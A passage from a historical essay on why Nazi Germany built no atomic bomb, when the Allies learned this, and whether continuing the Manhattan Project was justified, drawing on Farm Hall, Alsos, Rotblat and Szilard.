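| Cost | About $2 billion | About 10 million marks |
| Highly enriched uranium | About 70 kg by mid-August 1945 | No usable amount |
| Plutonium | About 560 g a day from three reactors | None |
| First self-sustaining reactor | December 1942 | None |
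| Heavy water | Over 20 tonnes from American plants by September 1945 | About 1.4 tonnes in the last reactor |

Popp and de Klerk convert 10 million marks to $2 million, which makes the German project a thousand times smaller than the American one. At the official exchange rate, it would be $4 million, or 500 times smaller. Either way, the electricity for one of the American separation plants cost more than the whole German project. The count of workers leaves out the people who made the materials. According to The New York Review of Books, the company that supplied most of the uranium plates used about two thousand women prisoners from the Sachsenhausen concentration camp.

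Germany spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, two hundred times as much as on uranium, which suggests it could have afforded a larger uranium programme. Popp and colleagues still think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. The American plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost $1.2 billion and used close to 1 per cent of American electricity, which would have been about 3 per cent of Germany's. Allied bombers could easily have found similar plants in Germany.

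Plutonium was cheaper. Popp and colleagues cannot rule out that Germany could have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started a determined project by about the middle of 1940, although they consider success very unlikely. But in 1940 Germany had just beaten France and saw no need for a new weapon, and by the time it needed one, it was probably too late to build it.

### The cave at Haigerloch

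After 1942 Heisenberg and Diebner ran competing reactor experiments. Heisenberg preferred uranium plates, which made the calculations easier, but Diebner got better results with cubes. The Research Council divided the scarce heavy water among the groups. Karl Wirtz, who built Heisenberg's Berlin reactors, later thought that Germany's combined uranium and heavy water could have sustained a chain reaction, but Popp and de Klerk found no sign that anyone had even discussed a joint experiment.

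Early in 1945, with Berlin under constant bombing, Heisenberg's group moved its equipment to a cave in Haigerloch, a small town in south-west Germany. There the group hung 664 cubes of natural uranium in about 1.4 tonnes of heavy water and surrounded them with graphite. The cubes weighed about five pounds each, according to Courthouse News, so the reactor held about 1.5 tonnes of uranium. Fermi's first working reactor contained more than 40 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide.

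The Haigerloch reactor multiplied the neutrons from its starting source nearly sevenfold, but the reaction died away when the source was gone. If each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before, the total is roughly

multiplication = 1 / (1 − k)

A sevenfold increase means k was about 0.85, below the 1 needed for a self-sustaining reaction. To reach 1, the group would have needed a larger reactor, with more uranium and heavy water.

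The German experimenters were lucky that their reactor never sustained a chain reaction. In 1939 Heisenberg had predicted that a reactor would settle at a steady temperature by itself, and nobody corrected him during the war. Their reactor had no control rods to stop a runaway reaction, and Popp and de Klerk think the experimenters would have died if it had worked.

Analysis of the surviving uranium confirms that no German reactor ran for long. In *Uranium from German Nuclear Power Projects of the 1940s*, Mayer, Wallenius and colleagues report that metal from the German experiments contained only the traces of plutonium that occur in natural uranium, less than a working reactor would have left.

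### Farm Hall

In July 1945 the British interned ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge fitted with hidden microphones. The group included Heisenberg, Hahn, Weizsäcker, Harteck and Diebner. When Diebner wondered aloud whether anyone was listening, Heisenberg laughed and told him that the British did not know "the real Gestapo methods".

On 6 August they heard that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Heisenberg suspected a bluff by "some dilettante in America", and Hahn told his colleagues that they were all second-raters if the Americans had a uranium bomb. The men had believed they were ahead, and the extracts that the physicist Jeremy Bernstein published in The New York Review of Books in 1992 leave little doubt that their surprise was real.

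That night Hahn asked Heisenberg how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Heisenberg answered that he had never worked it out, because he had never believed that anyone could get pure uranium-235. He then estimated it on the spot. A large explosion needs about eighty generations of fission, so he calculated how far neutrons would wander over that many generations andworked out that a sphere large enough to hold them would weigh "about a ton".

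Heisenberg had wrongly assumed that the sphere had to hold the neutrons all that time. Because each fission releases about two neutrons, the reaction will still grow if nearly half of them escape, so the critical mass is much smaller than a ton. He realised this within days, and on 14 August he gave his colleagues a lecture with a proper calculation that put the critical mass at 16 kilograms.

Bernstein thinks this figure is reasonably close, though he gives the true value as 58 kilograms, while Walker considers it still inaccurate. The comparison depends partly on the bomb's design, because a heavy shell that reflects neutrons back into the uranium lowers the critical mass a good deal. Frisch and Peierls had made a worse mistake in 1940, when they estimated the critical mass at about a pound, but this made a bomb look easy to build and helped persuade the British to start work on one.

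The German army's 1942 report had estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of uranium, so a belief by Heisenberg that it would need tons is probably not why Germany gave up. At Farm Hall, Hahn also reminded Heisenberg that he used to say 50 kilograms. The recordings made there don't show whether Heisenberg had once had a reasonable figure and forgotten where it came from, or had only repeated someone else's guess. They do show that on 6 August 1945 he had no worked-out theory of the bomb, and that he could produce one in about a week once he tried.

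The recordings are much weaker evidence of what anyone had wanted during the war. Within hours of the news, Weizsäcker suggested that they had not built the bomb because "all the physicists didn't want to do it on principle". Hahn replied that he did not believe it. Later that night Bagge, one of the younger men, called the idea absurd and told Diebner that it might be true of Weizsäcker "but not for all of us". These men had just learned that their rivals had beaten them, and they would soon have to explain their war work to the world. They may have forgotten the microphones, but they were also explaining themselves to one another. The original recordings are also lost, so historians rely largely on British translations.

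### Why there was no German bomb

Walker argues that Germany built no bomb mainly because officials judged in early 1942 that it would come too late. The timing supports him, since the army asked for a timetable just as its quick victories ended and gave up control of the project soon after hearing the answer. General Leeb, who ran Army Ordnance, wrote in 1947 that his office had not expected anyone to use an atomic bomb in that war with the research resources available. Diebner complained at Farm Hall that officials "were only interested in immediate results". The officials were right that no one would have a bomb in time for Germany's war, which ended ten weeks before the Trinity test.

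Critics have long found this account too kind to the scientists. *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German 'A-Bomb'*, a letter to Physics Today about one of Walker's early articles, objected that Walker made a failed project look creditable. Popp argues in *Langsame oder schnelle Neutronen?* that the scientists had their own reason to blame practical difficulties after the war, because they did not want other Germans to see them as saboteurs.

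Samuel Goudsmit, who examined the German work for the American army, argued in *Alsos* (1947) that the Germans had not understood the bomb. Bernstein draws much the same conclusion from the Farm Hall transcripts. Popp and colleagues go further and say that Germany never began a bomb project. They point out that the technical part of the 1942 report, which drew on some 140 secret papers, contains no work on plutonium and no mention of the fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, the reaction on which a uranium bomb depends. No German wrote anything like the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, so no German official saw a serious argument that a bomb could be small enough to build.

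Walker replies, correctly but misleadingly, that nobody in Britain or America fully understood bomb physics by the summer of 1942 either. Reed (2025) points out in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb* that the British and American reports of 1940 and 1941 had already dealt with critical mass, the force of the explosion and ways to set it off, and that the Germans had nothing comparable.

The two explanations fit together well. Officials who wanted quick results had no reason to pay for a weapon their own scientists described so vaguely, and the scientists had little reason to study a weapon nobody had ordered. A better calculation might have made more difference in 1940, as it did in Britain, but by 1942 it would probably not have saved the project.

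The third explanation, that Heisenberg held back on moral grounds, became popular through Robert Jungk's *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1957) and Thomas Powers's *Heisenberg's War* (1993). The best evidence for it dates from April 1941, before anyone needed an excuse. Rudolf Ladenburg, a German physicist in America, wrote to the head of the US government's uranium committee about a message that a refugee had just brought from Berlin. The message was that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work as much as possible because he feared what success would bring, and that the Americans should hurry.

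This was hearsay, and the records of Heisenberg's work do not support it. Walker finds no point in the war when Heisenberg slowed the project. In November 1941 Heisenberg wrote that a working reactor must be achieved "as quickly as possible". Two years later he told a colleague in the occupied Netherlands that a Europe under Germany might be a lesser evil than one under Russia. That is hard to reconcile with his claim at Farm Hall that he had not wanted Hitler to win.

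Even so, Walker thinks Heisenberg never pushed for a bomb as hard as he could have. From August 1941 the word "bomb" almost disappeared from the institute's official papers. A new patent application for a reactor left out the explosives that Weizsäcker had stressed, and by 1943 Heisenberg was lecturing on uranium-235 without mentioning its explosive potential. He had talked about explosives readily in February 1942, when the project needed money. In September 1941 he visited Niels Bohr, his old teacher, in occupied Copenhagen. Heisenberg and Weizsäcker later claimed that they had gone to seek Bohr's help in preventing all atomic bombs, but Bohr remembered no hint that they wanted to stop a German one.

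Popp and de Klerk revived a version of the moral explanation in 2023. They listed a dozen oddities, including the missing cyclotrons, the uranium that Harteck never got and the experiments that nobody combined. They argued that these oddities could not be a coincidence, because every one of them delayed the project, and that both Heisenberg and the army must have wanted to avoid a political decision to build a bomb. But a small, badly run project with a low priority would also have many delays. By 2026 Popp and de Klerk, now writing with Reed, were more careful. They asked whether the German physicists had deliberately kept their distance from a bomb for a brutal regime, and answered that "we will never know".

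### Speer's glowing star and the alleged tests

Another proposed explanation comes from Speer's story that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay by Haydn Belfield, lists fear of igniting the planet among Germany's reasons for holding back. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, disagrees, and the evidence supports him.

The army had already given up the project before Speer put his question to Heisenberg. Speer also kept supporting reactor research, which would have been odd if he had seriously feared an endless chain reaction, since the scientists were trying to start a chain reaction. The story comes from the memoirs he published more than twenty years after the war. Hitler may well have made the remark, but nothing suggests that it changed what Germany did.

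In *Hitlers Bombe* (2005), the historian Rainer Karlsch claimed that Germany had built and tested small nuclear weapons. He placed one test on the Baltic coast in the autumn of 1944 and another in Thuringia in March 1945, where he said hundreds of prisoners died. The devices supposedly used ordinary explosives to squeeze nuclear material until it fused. Popp and colleagues call such bombs impossible. The Americans needed a full fission bomb to ignite fusion, and Germany had neither the enriched uranium nor the plutonium to make one. In 2006 Germany's national measurement institute analysed soil from the Thuringian site and found no sign of a nuclear explosion.

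The Farm Hall recordings are also evidence against Karlsch's account. He says Diebner's group developed the weapons with support from Walther Gerlach, who ran the uranium project from early 1944. Both men were at Farm Hall. On the night of Hiroshima, Diebner said "we always thought we would need two years for one bomb", and Gerlach wept in his room because the Americans had done better. They would be unlikely to have reacted this way if they had tested a nuclear weapon five months earlier.

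Walker nevertheless credits Karlsch's book with new findings about the reactor experiments in the last year of the war, and those findings do not depend on its claims about the bombs.

### How wrong the Allies were

The Allies' estimates of German progress were least wrong on reactor physics. Popp and colleagues judge that Germany and the United States were roughly level in mid-1942, when Conant thought Germany might be a year ahead. Heisenberg's experiment in Leipzig and Fermi's in Chicago both showed an increase in neutrons within a month or two of each other. But Fermi was already using some 32 tonnes of graphite, while Heisenberg had about 140 kilograms of heavy water.

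Allied forecasts badly overestimated Germany's progress from physics research to industrial production. In July 1942, Compton believed that a German reactor had been running for months, but Germany still had no working reactor nearly three years later. Urey expected a full-scale separation plant by the summer of 1943, and Germany never began building one. Germany did real fission research but had no industrial-scale bomb project. The Allies had imagined an effort comparable to their own, when it was actually 500 to 1,000 times smaller.

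The Germans, in turn, underestimated the American program. Heisenberg recalled at Farm Hall that in the summer of 1944 the Foreign Office had heard of an American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden and asked him whether this was possible. He told them, "with complete conviction", that it was not.

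## When did the Allies learn the truth, and what did they do about it?

By the summer of 1942 British intelligence had good evidence that Germany was not building an atomic bomb. The British had come to believe this by about the beginning of 1944, but Groves did not accept it until late November or early December of that year. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed throughout.

| Date | Evidence | Who had it | How sure they were | Who didn't know |
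|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | A spy's report from Berlin | British intelligence | They trusted the spy but went on attacking German heavy water | The Americans |
| Summer 1942 | German journals, and talk from German visitors to Norway | British intelligence; the Americans saw similar journals | The British found it convincing; the Americans suspected a trick | The Americans did not hear the British conclusion |
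| Around January 1944 | The British assessment | The British and Groves's intelligence staff | The British were fairly sure, Groves was not | Nearly all the project's scientists |
| November 1944 | Letters and papers from Strasbourg | Groves and his staff | Almost certain | Most of Los Alamos |
| April 1945 | German laboratories, uranium and scientists | Groves and the army's leaders | Certain | The public |

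### Reports from Berlin and Norway

Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian who worked in scientific publishing in Berlin, spied for Britain. According to Watson's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), Rosbaud met a group of physicists at a restaurant off the Kurfürstendamm between 4 and 10 June 1942, just after Heisenberg had spoken to Speer and the generals. He learned that Germany would not go ahead with a bomb, and that the German scientists did not think the British or Americans could build one either. He flew to Oslo and gave the news to the Norwegian resistance to pass on to London.

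At about the same time R. V. Jones, the physicist in charge of British scientific intelligence, noticed that German journals reaching London through Sweden and Switzerland contained papers on fission that should have been secret. The authors had done the work in 1940 or 1941 but had submitted it only between February and April 1942. Jones inferred that the authorities had banned publication while they hoped for a bomb, and had lifted the ban once they decided that one was not feasible. The dates fit well, because the German army was giving up the uranium project in those same months.

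That summer, three German scientists visiting the heavy-water plant at Vemork, Norway, told the resistance that Germany was not working on a bomb. One of them, Karl Wirtz, worked with Heisenberg in Berlin. A senior Norwegian at the plant reported that its heavy water was going to only two addresses, the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics and a factory in Leipzig, which suggested that it was being used for laboratory research.

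Together these reports were quite strong evidence. Rosbaud and the visitors to Norway were both passing on what German physicists said, so the same lie or misunderstanding could have affected both. Jones, however, had worked from dates in journals. The main gap was uranium-235. A plant for separating it would not have needed heavy water, so the Allies could not tell from the Vemork deliveries whether Germany had one.

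Watson seems to overstate British certainty in writing that for well over a year Churchill's government "knew that Berlin would have no bomb". The British sent raiders to Vemork in November 1942 and again in February 1943. Even in 1944 James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the American project, worried about strange structures the Germans were building on the French and Belgian coasts. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, Chadwick asked Rotblat whether the Germans could use them to fire radioactive shells at London. Rotblat calculated that the Germans could not make enough radioactive material.

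The physicist Harry Lustig (2008) asked this question in the title of a talk, *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects for an Atomic Bomb?* The British probably had enough evidence in 1942 to think a German bomb unlikely, but not enough to stop worrying about one. They grew more confident in 1943, by which time they were decoding German messages about rockets, new submarines and jet aircraft but finding nothing about an atomic project. This silence was better evidence than the one that had frightened the Americans in 1942, because a large project should have left some trace in the decoded messages.

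### Why good news was hard to believe

Watson suggests several reasons why London did not share its intelligence. Intelligence services hate to expose their sources, and Britain and the United States had fallen out over nuclear research. Some British officials also feared that the news would weaken the Allied effort, and many in London wanted the Allies to have the bomb whatever Germany did.

Watson thinks that if the Allies had pooled their intelligence, they might well have decided not to build the bomb. This is doubtful for the original decision, because Roosevelt approved large-scale development on 17 June 1942, within two weeks of the gathering at the restaurant. Rosbaud's news could have influenced later decisions, such as the approval of full production facilities that December. But the British had seen all the reassuring reports and still supported the project, so the same reports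 would probably not have persuaded the Americans to abandon it.

Secrecy also hindered intelligence work within the American government. The army, the navy and the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime spy agency, each picked up scraps of information about German science. Few of their agents knew any physics. Houghton quotes Goudsmit's remark that "a Mata Hari with a Ph.D. in physics is rare". Teaching agents what to look for would have risked revealing that the Americans wanted a bomb themselves.

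After Groves took over atomic intelligence in the autumn of 1943, his assistant Robert Furman had to ask other departments roundabout questions about earthquakes, and about factories that took in a lot of raw material and sent almost nothing out. Another of Groves's officers, Horace Calvert, got a desk in the London embassy without telling the ambassador what he was really doing there.

The fear of deception made things worse because any reassuring report could itself seem suspicious. American scientists dismissed the German journals as a trick, although much the same evidence had convinced Jones. For such a trick, the Germans would have had to give away genuine research on fission and invent a pattern of dates in the hope that somebody in London would notice it. A better test of a suspected deception is to ask what the enemy would have had to give up and whether they could have expected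 it to work.

Some of the testimony was out of date. Niels Bohr escaped from Denmark, reached the United States in December 1943 and told Furman about Heisenberg's visit to Copenhagen. Houghton thinks it safe to assume that Bohr gave Furman the same account he gave after the war, that Heisenberg had left him with the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. Bohr was an excellent witness, but he and Heisenberg had spoken in September 1941, before the German army lost interest.

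Groves also had a sensible reason to be slow to believe reports that Germany had no bomb. The Allies might lose London if he believed a false report, whereas ignoring a true one would waste some effort on spying and air raids. If, to use invented numbers, the British reports lowered the estimated chance of a German bomb from two in five to one in twenty, he could still reasonably have thought that too high to ignore. This was a good reason to look for better evidence, and he did.

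According to Watson, the Americans learned at the very end of 1943 that Germany would have no bomb. Groves was not inclined to trust the British view. Furman and Calvert went to London in January 1944 to set up an exchange of information. The British, who had been watching German physicists since 1940, expected to be the senior partners, but Houghton writes that Groves meant to get as much information from them as he could and give back as little as possible. He planned his own mission to Europe without telling them. When they found out, they considered sending a rival team, then asked to join his as junior partners.

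### The papers at Strasbourg

Groves's mission, called Alsos, followed the Allied armies across Europe to find German scientists, uranium and research papers. "Alsos" is Greek for "grove", and Groves was furious when he learned this because the name could have revealed his involvement, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014). Boris Pash, an army security officer, commanded the mission, and Goudsmit was its chief scientist. Goudsmit knew many of the German physicists personally, and because he had not worked on the bomb, the Germans could not have learned much about it by capturing him.

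The mission found uranium ore near Antwerp and in southern France. Big Think reports that documents from Rennes and Eindhoven pointed to the university at Strasbourg, where Weizsäcker had taken a post. French troops freed the city in November 1944, and Pash rounded up several German physicists disguised as medics. They refused to talk but had left their papers behind.

Goudsmit read letters in which Weizsäcker and his colleagues gossiped and complained about their work. The Germans were still trying to get a reactor to run. Goudsmit concluded that they had no bomb and were "not likely to have one in a reasonable time", as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

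These letters were better evidence than anything the Allies had seen. The physicists had written them to one another for ordinary reasons, and a forger would have needed to invent months of believable shop talk between people Goudsmit knew. Alsos went on searching because the letters could not rule out a separate team that Weizsäcker had never heard of, but such a team would have lacked Heisenberg and most of Germany's other nuclear physicists.

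The search ended in April 1945. Near Stassfurt, in central Germany, Allied troops and Groves's officers recovered about 1,100 tons of uranium ore that the Germans had taken from Belgium. On 23 April Groves told Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, that this seemed to remove any possibility of a German atomic bomb in the war. That week Pash's men found the last German reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. Alsos also seized German data, much of which the American government kept secret until the 1970s, as *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* points out.

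In his book on the mission, Goudsmit recalled telling an army officer how wonderful it was that the Germans had no bomb, because now the Americans would not have to use theirs. The officer answered that if the Americans had such a weapon, they were going to use it.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat began working on the bomb in Liverpool in 1939 because he believed that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. When he reached Los Alamos early in 1944 and saw how much effort the bomb required, he doubted that Germany could build one during the war. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said he stayed because the Germans might have found a shortcut.

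In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, Rotblat describes a dinner at Chadwick's house in March 1944, where Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally. Bohr also warned him of a nuclear arms race between East and West. Late that year, Rotblat heard that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to leave.

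The head of intelligence at Los Alamos accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb, and produced a thick file as evidence. Rotblat could show that many of the dates and conversations in it were invented. The officer admitted the file was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. A correspondent of Rotblat's wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2005 that security officials had threatened to arrest Rotblat if he did. His colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

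Rotblat thought that most of the scientists who stayed were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Those with moral doubts most often told him that they were curious whether the theory was right and wanted to put off any debate until after the test. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared damaging their careers.

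He pieced this together from conversations he had before he resigned and long after the war, since he could not discuss the subject during his last weeks at Los Alamos. People may also have given him more creditable reasons than their real ones, though curiosity and fear for one's career are not very flattering. His account leaves out a simple explanation for why his colleagues stayed in 1944, which is that many of them had not heard the news about Germany. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, that Groves tried to limit the spread of the news to keep the scientists working. But this cannot explain why hardly anyone left after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

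### What historians have questioned

Rotblat published his story forty years after the events, and Groves had died in 1970. Rotblat admitted that he could not vouch for Groves's exact words. In his 1989 interview, he remembered Groves saying that subduing the Russians was one purpose of the project, which is a much weaker claim than saying it was the real purpose.

Norris checked Groves's appointment book and found that Groves was in Los Alamos twice that March, so the dinner could have taken place. Groves also told a government hearing in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis. Testifying in the middle of the Cold War, he may have exaggerated his foresight, but he probably did say something like what Rotblat remembered.

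Rotblat stayed for another eight months after the remark, so it did not prompt his resignation. He told his correspondent that he resigned because of the news about Germany. In 1989 he was sure that Chadwick had given him this news in October 1944, a month before Alsos reached Strasbourg. This surprised his interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, who knew of no such information before the Alsos discovery. An October date would make sense if Chadwick was passing on the British view, which was by then nearly a year old. In that case, Rotblat learned the truth before most Americans because he belonged to the British team.

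Wellerstein reports a less heroic explanation from Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, who argues that Rotblat was partly pushed out. Groves was angry that French scientists who had worked with the British in Canada wanted to visit their old chief in Paris, a known Communist. Chadwick could calm Groves by removing non-British members from his team, and Rotblat had insisted on remaining a Polish citizen. Rotblat, however, remembered Chadwick being unhappy that his resignation would upset the Americans.

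Both could be true if Rotblat asked to go in the autumn and Chadwick later found it convenient to agree. If Rotblat's dates are right, the French dispute can hardly have given him the idea, because it came to a head only in December. But those dates depend largely on his memory, and *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers he kept contradict parts of his account. Rotblat also warned in 1985 that he was leaving out personal matters that might be important.

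Rotblat did not give up nuclear physics at once. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) reports that Chadwick wanted him to rebuild the Liverpool laboratory and organise the data that British scientists were bringing home from America. For some years Rotblat taught physics to people he knew would work on the British bomb. Brown still calls his departure "no less noble" for being complicated. The evidence for his main reason for leaving is fairly good, because he gave it consistently and it matches his reason for joining.

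### From Germany to Japan

American officials were considering Japan as a target well before they learned the truth about Germany's bomb project. Makhijani (2003) traces this to 5 May 1943, when the committee that oversaw the American project first discussed targets. Its members favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, an island base in the Pacific, partly because the Germans could learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode. At this stage, then, fear of a German bomb was one reason not to target Germany. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in private that the bomb might "perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese".

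Groves gave two different accounts of the plans for Germany. In a memorandum of 23 April 1945, the day he told Marshall that the German danger was over, he wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan", as quoted in IEER's *Always the Target*. Long after the war he said that Roosevelt had been "perfectly prepared" on 30 December 1944 to use the bomb on Germany, because the Allied offensive had stalled in the Battle of the Bulge. Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop* reported this as an answer to the charge that Americans would drop atomic bombs only on Asians, so Groves had a reason to stress it. The two statements could both be true, since Roosevelt could have been willing to bomb Germany even if the plan had always been to bomb Japan.

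If Groves remembered the December meeting correctly, it took place about a month after the discovery at Strasbourg. Roosevelt was considering the bomb as a way to win a battle against an enemy who did not have one, whereas Frisch and Peierls had proposed it in 1940 as a deterrent.

The Americans did not fear a Japanese bomb either. Houghton writes that their intelligence services did not try hard to find out about Japanese atomic work, because they thought Japan lacked the uranium, industry and physicists needed for a bomb. So nobody could justify the American bomb as a deterrent against Japan, as they had against Germany. The case for continuing was now that the bomb might end the war sooner.

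Wellerstein, in a passage quoted by the National Museum, describes the change in the project's purpose as gradual. He points out that this change makes scientists such as Szilard look as though they changed their minds about the bomb. Szilard had wanted a bomb to deter Hitler, so he could consistently oppose dropping one on a country that could not retaliate with one of its own.

### Szilard, the Franck Report and the petition

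Szilard tried to reach Roosevelt in March 1945, again with a letter from Einstein, but the President died before reading it. In May Szilard went to see James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state. By Szilard's later account, Byrnes thought a display of the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage in eastern Europe. Byrnes also said Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

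The Franck Report followed on 11 June. It acknowledged that fear of a German bomb had been the compelling reason for building one so fast. It opposed a surprise attack on Japan because it expected such an attack to destroy the trust needed for an agreement on international control. It suggested that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. In response to the argument about money, it said that the public would understand why a country might keep a weapon ready without using it, as the public had understood with poison gas.

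By then a committee advising Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. Four of the project's senior scientists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, reported on 16 June that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They had been asked about ending the war, while the Chicago group was mainly concerned with relations between countries afterward.

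In July Szilard circulated a petition to the President, and seventy scientists signed the final version. They explained that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, and that the defeat of Germany had removed this danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had made the terms of surrender public and Japan had refused them. Even these scientists did not ask him to stop the work or to rule out using the bomb altogether.

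Szilard's petition went up through the project's chain of command and never reached Truman. Groves was meanwhile collecting evidence against Szilard. In letters reprinted in *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, he asked for help from Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, in whose Oxford laboratory Szilard had once worked. Cherwell replied that Szilard had always had "rather a bee in his bonnet" about the international consequences, and that he had not taken their conversation very seriously. The government did not begin to declassify the petition until 1957.

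### Why the project went on

*The Early Days of Pugwash*, a Physics Today article about the peace conferences that Rotblat helped found, describes the pace of work on the bomb as "undiminished" after Hitler's defeat. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that he could not remember his laboratory ever working harder to speed things up than it did after the German surrender.

Officials had other reasons to build the bomb before the German threat, the original one, disappeared. They were discussing Japanese targets eighteen months before Strasbourg, and Groves was already thinking about the Soviet Union. By 1945 the government had spent nearly two billion dollars, and thousands of people had spent years working on a bomb that was almost ready. Ending a war that was killing thousands of people a week was a serious reason to continue, but the money already spent was not, because stopping or continuing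 would not recover it.

New reasons can justify finishing a project begun for another purpose, but someone should have to show that those reasons are good enough, and nobody did that for the bomb. As far as anyone knows, neither Roosevelt nor Bush had said in 1942 what they would do if there turned out to be no German bomb. They could have agreed then to reconsider the project if intelligence found no large German plants, or when Germany surrendered.

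Byrnes asked Roosevelt for an outside review in March 1945 because he was worried that the project might fail after costing so much. He wanted to know whether the bomb would work. The scientists who tried to ask whether the country still needed it, such as Szilard, had no official way to get an answer.

A review in December 1944 would probably not have stopped the project, because the war in the Pacific was still going on and American officials already distrusted Stalin. But the government would have had to make the case for using the bomb against Japan on its own merits, seven months before the bomb was ready. It would also have had more time to consider a warning or a demonstration. The Chicago scientists did not raise these possibilities in writing until June 1945, when the plans for an attack were well advanced.

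Einstein had no part in the Manhattan Project because army intelligence considered him a security risk. In 1947 he told Newsweek that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail to make a bomb. In 1954 he told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter to Roosevelt was the one great mistake of his life, though he added that the danger of a German bomb gave him some justification.

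## Was building the bomb reasonable on what was known?

Building the bomb was reasonable in 1942. Continuing in 1943 was also reasonable for the Americans, although they should have tried harder to find out what Germany was doing. After November 1944, nobody who knew the facts could justify the project by pointing to Germany, so it needed another justification.

### A false belief and a sensible choice

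Germany's lack of a bomb doesn't by itself show that the Allies were wrong to build one, because people can act sensibly on a belief that turns out to be false. Insuring a house isn't a mistake just because the house never burns down. Whether the insurance was sensible depends on how likely a fire seemed, how bad it would have been and what the insurance cost.

The case for building the bomb required only a serious chance that Germany would get one, and Conant's estimate gave the Allies good reason to think there was such a chance. His estimate was more careful than some beliefs of 1942, such as Compton's that a German reactor was already running, and the case did not depend on those wilder beliefs.

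*Are you really in a race?* calls the race with Germany a mistake, but Belfield, who wrote it, thinks the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", given what they knew at the time. One reader complained that the essay suffered from hindsight, because a murderous dictatorship might have got the bomb first. Belfield replied that what people did between 1939 and 1942 was defensible, but that accurate information would have been useful in 1942 and 1943. He also found it interesting that the work did not stop when the truth came out.

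Belfield's dates are a good guide because the decisions changed over time. Until late 1941 the American government was paying only for research. This cost little and didn't commit anyone to building a bomb, so even a small chance of a German bomb justified it. In 1942 Roosevelt had to decide whether to build enormous plants in the middle of a war. Building them required a stronger reason, which Conant's estimate provided.

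Whether it was reasonable to continue in 1943 depends on whose knowledge counts. The Americans running the project had not heard the reassuring British conclusion, so continuing was reasonable on what they knew. But they were partly responsible for not knowing, because Groves did not send anyone to London to arrange an exchange of information until January 1944. The British were also at fault for not sharing their conclusion.

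After the discovery of the Strasbourg papers in November 1944, Groves could no longer honestly believe that the Allies were racing Hitler, but the many scientists at Los Alamos who had not heard the news still could.

### Choosing by the worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It is tempting when the stakes are very high and the probabilities are unclear. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, describes it as extremely pessimistic.

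If a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the worst outcome of building one is the end of life on earth. The worst outcome of holding back seems to be that Hitler alone has the bomb. Compton said that Nazi slavery would be better than the destruction of mankind. If he was right, maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, implies that the Allies should not build the bomb, however unlikely ignition is.

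But a German explosion would carry the same risk, so extinction is also the worst outcome of holding back. Building and holding back then tie under maximin, and choosing between them requires a tie-breaking rule. Compton's ranking favours restraint only if Germany was not going to explode a bomb, and if he had known that, he would have had much less reason to want an American one.

Once the physicists had ruled out ignition, the answer depended on how far ahead they looked. If only outcomes up to 1945 count, maximin favours building, because a war in which both sides have the bomb is probably less bad than one in which only Hitler has it. If the Cold War counts too, the worst outcome of building is a war fought with thousands of hydrogen bombs, which would be far worse than Hitler having a few atomic ones. But holding back would not have ruled out such a war, because other countries knew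 the physics too, so the two options may tie again under maximin.

A related rule, minimax regret, avoids this problem. Regret here is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the air could ignite and Germany was going to explode a bomb anyway, Allied restraint would save nobody, so building would cause no regret. If Germany was not going to explode one, the Allies would have destroyed the world for nothing. That is the largest regret possible, so the rule leads to Compton's conclusion. If the air could not ignite, the rule favours building as long as an unopposed Nazi bomb would be worse than the harm of starting the nuclear age early.

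Neither rule takes account of probability, so both can give absurd results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of a choice between an option worth either 7 or 6 and one worth either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the second has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 15.

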